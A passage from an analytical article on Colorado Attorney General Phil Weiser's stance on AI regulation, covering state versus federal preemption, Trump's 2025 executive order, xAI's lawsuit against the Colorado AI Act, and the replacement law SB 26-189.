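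He had set nearly the same condition for privacy in 2019, and he quoted that statement in a footnote to the letter. His model for enforcement then was the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled financial regulation. State attorneys general can sue companies that break the federal consumer protection standards set by the act.

State enforcement matters because a federal rule achieves little if the federal agency in charge stops enforcing it. In his August 17 speech, Weiser complained that the Trump administration had ended the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which would be an obvious candidate to police a national AI law. If states could enforce that law, a change of administration would not let companies escape it. The drawback for companies is that dozens of attorneys general might interpret the same federal rule differently in their lawsuits until the courts settled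 its meaning, which could bring back some of the patchwork.

Weiser has not drafted a federal bill, but his September speech and November letter together give an outline:

- The law would concentrate on high-risk uses, especially decisions with serious legal or personal consequences, such as access to credit, education, housing or a job.
- People would learn which decisions AI powers, what data informs those decisions and how to challenge them.
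- Companies would have to test high-risk systems reliably and assess their likely effects, with outside auditors checking some of the work.
- Enforcement would come after the fact, with attention to actual harm.
- Most duties would fall on developers, and young companies would be exempt until they reached a certain size.
- Federal oversight would extend to chatbots that endanger children. In August he had also urged Congress to pass a law along the lines of the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on the harm social media does to minors.

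Most of the first four items come from a comment that Weiser and 22 other attorneys general sent in June 2023 to the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration. According to his office's announcement, *Attorney General Phil Weiser urges federal agency to prioritize transparent, risk-based approach* (2023), he led the group with colleagues from Virginia, Tennessee and Connecticut. They wanted more oversight for a medical decision than for an entertainment recommendation. They also considered AI less risky when it makes suggestions to a person than when it decides by itself. That distinction is reasonable for a doctor who reviews a suggested diagnosis, but less so for a manager who interviews only the people at the top of the software's list of 2,000 applicants.

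Weiser's outline therefore predates both the Colorado AI Act and the moratorium, so he is unlikely to have invented it to soften his opposition to the ban. It also resembles the Act more than his criticism of the Act would suggest. Nearly all the high-risk decisions he listed in September are on the Act's list of consequential decisions. The outline and the Act would both give people notice and a way to challenge the outcome, and both rely on impact assessments. The main differences are that Weiser would put more of the burden on developers, exempt more small companies and do more of the enforcement afterwards.

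Developers may not be able to meet that requirement alone. A bank that uses AI in rejecting a loan application knows that it did so and has the applicant's address. The company that built the software may not know that the applicant exists. Weiser's transparency requirement would therefore need to bind deployers, such as the bank, too. He partly conceded this in May, when he suggested that deployers might disclose their use of AI.

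Weiser said the main focus should be on developers of high-risk systems, and he gave "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products, as an example. The developer of a hiring tool can test it for bias in hiring, but the developer of a foundation model cannot test for every use a customer might find. An employer could, for instance, use an ordinary chatbot to rank CVs. If developers are responsible only for intended uses, as Weiser suggested in 2024, perhaps nobody would have to assess that use.

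### A minimum or a limit

Other opponents of the moratorium wanted a different kind of federal law. On November 21, 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta told congressional leaders that any federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that Congress would set a minimum and states could go further where they thought it necessary. California had just passed transparency and reporting requirements for developers of the most advanced AI models, meant to guard against catastrophic harm, and Bonta did not want a weaker federal law to displace them. He signed the joint letter four days later.

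If Congress required developers to report serious AI accidents within 30 days and California wanted 15, Bonta's approach would let California keep its shorter deadline, and a national company would have to meet both. Under Weiser's approach, the federal deadline would probably be the only one, and his office could sue a company that missed it. Weiser's approach does more to reduce the patchwork of state rules, but Bonta's better protects people in states that pass their own AI laws if the federal law turns out to be weak.

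Dodd-Frank falls between the two. Its consumer protection provisions let attorneys general enforce federal rules and generally let states protect consumers more than federal law does. Weiser took the enforcement part as his model. He has not explained why a federal AI law shouldn't also allow stronger state protections, although his worry about compliance costs suggests a reason.

*'Humans must stay in control'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the National Governors Association has since proposed a division in which a federal framework covers national risks and states protect consumers, workers and children. That would leave the states more authority than Weiser's 2025 condition, under which he would have let a strong federal law take over most consumer protection rules for AI. As governor, he will have to decide whether he would still accept such a law.

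Weiser also did not say how strict a federal law must be to count as robust, or who would judge. In practice Congress would, because it decides whether to preempt and the states have no veto. The sponsors of a weak law with broad preemption would surely call it robust, and Weiser's letter sets no minimum that would prove them wrong. He did not list the exceptions implied by "in most areas" either, though he might have wanted to keep child safety for the states, since he singled out laws "aimed at safeguarding our children".

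Weiser also did not explain what should happen when a federal law becomes outdated. His example of a bad technology law is Section 230, whose broad wording stayed much the same while the platforms changed. A national AI law could also fall out of date, and if it preempted state laws, only Congress could fix it. Weiser wants the law to be flexible and based on principles, which would help, but he has not proposed an expiry date for the preemption or a way for states to regain their powers if Congress fails to update the law.

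## The executive order, the xAI lawsuit and Colorado's new law, December 2025 to December 2026

After Congress refused to pass a moratorium, President Trump tried to restrain the states by executive order. On November 19, 2025, news broke of a draft order that would withhold federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, including California and Colorado, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Hurdles Await Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026). Weiser soon threatened to sue. The final order, which Trump signed on December 11, no longer mentioned California's law but still gave Colorado's as an example of excessive regulation.

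### What the order did

In the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump complained that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results". The worry has some basis, because a nervous lender might adjust the scores of a model that predicts loan defaults accurately but rejects one racial group more often. But the Colorado AI Act covered only unlawful differences in treatment or impact, so much of his complaint is about discrimination law in general.

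The order gave federal officials several tasks:

- The US attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force that would do nothing except challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify onerous state laws. States with such laws would lose access to certain leftover funds from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme, known as BEAD, as far as federal law allowed.
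- Other agencies had to consider whether to limit discretionary grants to states that had no such law or that signed a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws.
- White House advisers had to draft a preemption bill for Congress, which would leave alone state laws on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI.

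None of this cancelled a state law, as the law firm Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) points out. A president's order directs only the executive branch, and preempting a state law requires a statute from Congress or action by an agency using power Congress has given it. Brianna Titone, a Democratic state representative in Colorado, said that "an executive order is not law", according to KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order banning states from creating* (2025). The task force would have to persuade a judge that a state law was invalid for some reason other than the order.

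The funding threat could work without a court ruling, because a state might drop its law to keep the money. Weiser focused on this threat. In his November letter to Congress, he repeated that the Act needed revision, but he called federal attempts to force a change "through intimidation and the illegal withholding of funds" unlawful and unconstitutional. He could make this argument without defending the Act. After Trump signed the order, Weiser said Colorado would challenge it in court.

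Weiser had a good case on the broadband money. Brian McGrail, a Commerce Department adviser in the Biden administration, wrote in an op-ed quoted by Broadband Breakfast that the BEAD law is about connecting places to broadband and never mentions AI. McGrail also expected courts to apply the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it decides matters of vast economic and political significance.

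Weiser had not sued over the executive order by January 27, 2026, and there is no sign that he did later. He was willing to take the administration to court on other matters. Phil Weiser for Governor's *Phil Weiser’s Colorado Blueprint* (2026), his campaign plan, counts 64 lawsuits against it by mid-May. The most likely explanation is that the order did not itself take money from Colorado, and courts usually require a plaintiff to show an actual or imminent loss. He did lead a bipartisan group of attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia in a letter to the Federal Communications Commission on December 17, arguing that it had no authority to preempt state AI laws.

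### xAI sues Weiser

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser in his official capacity on April 9, 2026, to stop him from enforcing the Act. The Act was due to take effect on June 30.

In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI argued that the Act violated the First Amendment by forcing it to change what Grok says to match Colorado's views on race and other disputed subjects. The company relied heavily on an exception in the definition of algorithmic discrimination for uses of AI meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that Colorado took a side and denied people the equal protection of the laws by allowing that kind of unequal treatment while banning others.

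xAI, which has no offices in Colorado, also claimed that the Act unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce by applying wherever an AI system affected a Colorado resident. It argued that terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" were too vague, and objected that the legislature had left Weiser to define them through rules he would then enforce, with penalties of $20,000 per violation.

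xAI said the Act covered Grok because personnel departments can use it to screen CVs and mortgage brokers can use it to process applications. If so, xAI would have owed reasonable care over foreseeable discrimination in hiring and lending decisions that other firms made, a concrete example of the trouble with putting most duties on developers, as Weiser preferred.

The company also used Weiser's own statements against him, citing the June 2024 letter promising revisions, the May 2025 request for a delay and his remark that the bill was "really problematic". It told the court that he and Polis had "publicly (and repeatedly) acknowledged" the Act's flaws. These statements did little for the free speech claim, because a law can be unwise without being unconstitutional. They were more useful on interstate commerce, because one of the tests xAI invoked weighs a law's burdens against its local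 benefits, and Weiser had spent two years saying that the burdens were too high.

On April 24 the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on xAI's side. It was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law under Trump's order, according to the National Law Review (2026). The department argued that the Act violated the Equal Protection Clause by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups and by excusing discrimination intended to advance diversity. It did not argue that the order overrode Colorado's law.

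The second half of that argument, about the diversity exception, looks stronger because the government could say that the exception licensed intentional discrimination. The law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* summarises the claim this way. A ruling against Colorado on the first half would threaten much more than AI regulation, because federal employment law has long restricted some practices that disadvantage a group unintentionally.

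### The agreement not to enforce the Act

That spring, Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in a motion to pause the case rather than fight it on its merits, according to StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit* (2026). He told the court that he did not intend to write rules for the Act, or for any law that replaced it, until the legislative session ended in May. He also did not intend to enforce either law until he had finished the rules.

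Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the pause on April 27. Companies would face no penalty or investigation for anything they did up to 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction to temporarily block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). xAI would have to make that request or amend its complaint within 28 days of Colorado adopting rules or a new law, HR Dive (2026) reported.

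Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that the delay could leave Coloradans exposed to "the real and documented harms of AI" in decisions about their lives and work. He agreed that the Act could be improved, but thought it was "well past time" for its protections to take effect.

Weiser arguably gave up little in April. The Act was still two months from taking effect, he had already postponed the rules so that legislators could revise the Act, and a working group appointed by Polis had published a proposed replacement in March.

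But the agreement went further than his earlier postponement of the rules, which had left the Act's own duties due to begin on June 30. The agreement made those duties unenforceable, protected companies from later penalties for what they did in the meantime, and covered a replacement law that nobody had yet introduced. If the legislature had failed again, as it had twice in 2025, Colorado would have had an AI law that no one enforced. Hall's criticism was therefore fair as a warning, although the legislature acted before the Act's start date.

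### Senate Bill 26-189

Legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, late on May 1. A Senate committee approved it unanimously four days later, and Polis signed it on May 14, the day after the session was due to end.

The new law mainly requires disclosure. Businesses must tell people when "automated decision-making technology" makes a major decision about them, and give them more information on request if the decision goes against them, according to Westword's *"Massive Amounts of Money" Doomed Colorado's Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* (2026). The legislature dropped the earlier law's requirements for reasonable care against discrimination, regular risk assessments and detailed advance disclosures. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Colorado's AI Law Blocked by Federal Judge Amid xAI Lawsuit* (2026), from the aggregator PulseAugur.

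The bill also included a right to cure violations, much like the cure period Weiser's office had allowed under the Colorado Privacy Act. The working group had proposed up to 90 days. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both the 2024 Act and its replacement, called that a "get-out-of-jail-free card". His bill cut the period to 60 days and ended the right in 2030, but was otherwise almost identical to the group's draft.

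Weiser had favoured disclosure by deployers and a chance for companies to correct mistakes. But he had also wanted developers to test and assess their products. Rodriguez described the new bill as having "no testing, no requirements" beyond telling people that an automated decision had been made. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, also regretted the loss of safety and testing requirements.

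The changes also removed many of the provisions xAI had attacked, which might make some or all of its claims moot, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). No judge had found the Act unconstitutional when Colorado rewrote it, and the case was still open when Gibson summarised it on June 1 in *xAI v. Weiser* (2026). At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) still listed as an open question whether the Justice Department's task force would obtain a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

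### Correction or surrender?

Weiser had told Congress that a state with a bad AI law should improve it. Colorado's new law could be an example of a state doing so, or of a state giving in to federal pressure.

Rodriguez was unhappy that the new bill was less comprehensive, and blamed money and the Trump administration. He told a Senate committee on May 5 that technology companies had spent "massive amounts of money" to influence AI policy, enough to build a new wing on the Capitol. He presented the bill as a response to an administration that had "decided to go a different direction on regulating AI". In December he had sounded more defiant, calling Trump's attack on his law "a feather in my cap" and saying the states could not wait for the federal government, according to Colorado Politics' *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order* (2025).

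The dates support a different account. In June 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, Weiser, Polis and Rodriguez promised to narrow the Act. Polis's working group was already looking for a compromise when Trump signed the order, and it published its draft weeks before xAI sued, so the lawsuit can't have produced that text. Adam Fox, a consumer advocate who served on the group, told senators that all sides had made concessions.

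Federal pressure probably still mattered. Polis said in December that the working group wanted a new bill partly to avoid losing broadband money, which is the kind of influence Weiser had called unlawful. No one introduced the bill until a week after the Justice Department joined the lawsuit, though the approaching end of the session would also explain the timing. Legislators who preferred the old Act had little leverage by then, because blocking the compromise would have kept a law that Weiser, its only enforcer, had agreed not to enforce.

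Colorado corrected its law mostly for its own reasons, but it took two years and removed more than Weiser had asked for. The result is disappointing for a supposed laboratory of democracy, because nobody ever had to comply with the original law, so the state never learned whether the impact assessments were as costly as Weiser feared or as useful as their supporters hoped.

### Congress returns to preemption

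The White House published a legislative framework on March 20, 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, who had helped draft the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, who had opposed it, released a more detailed proposal, a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Four other House members from both parties joined them.

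For three years, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on the use or deployment of models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, part of California's watermarking law, and California, New York and Illinois safety laws for the most advanced models.

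In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. The draft defined these as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could enforce the standards.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the present minimum for state AI laws into a federal limit. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, welcomed the attention to catastrophic risk but thought the draft did not justify taking power from the states.

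Weiser does not appear to have commented on the draft. Judging by his stated conditions, he would probably have preferred it to the moratorium, because it paired preemption with federal duties and let attorneys general enforce them. The three-year limit also dealt with a problem he had not resolved, since states would regain their powers if Congress failed to update the law. Most of Colorado's new law would probably have survived, because it concerns the use of AI in decisions about people.

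It is harder to guess whether he would have called the draft "robust and protective". The high-risk uses he cares most about are decisions on jobs, credit and housing, and chatbots that harm children, while the federal safety duties were mostly about catastrophes. But the draft took less power from the states than the federal law he had in mind, so he could reasonably have accepted narrower protections in return.

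On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to invite comments on a draft policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast, the draft treats laws like the Colorado AI Act as preempted by implication where they conflict with federal regulation. Colorado had replaced that Act seven weeks before the vote. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

The six sponsors of the June draft introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as referred to two House committees. The bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for deployers and users, and protections for minors.

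On November 19 Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws more protective than the bill, Broadband Breakfast reported. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which improves her proposal's chances there. The proposal is much closer to the minimum standard that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, demanded in 2025 than to Weiser's offer to let a strong federal law preempt the states in most areas, which he may never have to honor.

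### Governor-elect Weiser

Weiser defeated US Senator Michael Bennet in the Democratic primary for governor on June 30, 2026 (ABA Journal, *Ex-dean of University of Colorado Law School on state's ballot for governor*, 2026), and won the general election in November. He will succeed Polis, the moratorium's most prominent Democratic supporter in Colorado.

He has promised little on AI itself, and the summary of his campaign plan contains no pledge on general AI regulation. He pledges to ban "algorithmic price collusion" by corporate landlords, meaning the use of shared software to push up rents, a practice he had already fought as attorney general. He would also sign legislation holding social media companies accountable for harm to children and review the costs and benefits of all state regulations. In the plan, he also promises to protect Colorado's right to pass its own laws from pressure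 by the Trump administration, but that passage does not mention the AI order.

During the primary, Weiser and Bennet said that Colorado should attract data centres but needed strong guardrails on their use of power and water, according to The Sum & Substance's *Nuanced differences on business issues separate Democratic gubernatorial hopefuls*. After the election, his transition website, Building Colorado's Future (2026), put housing, health care, the economy, and rights and freedoms first.

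As governor, Weiser will be able to sign or veto changes to Colorado's AI law, but the next attorney general will enforce it. If the rules aren't complete when Weiser leaves his current office in January, his successor will also have to finish them.
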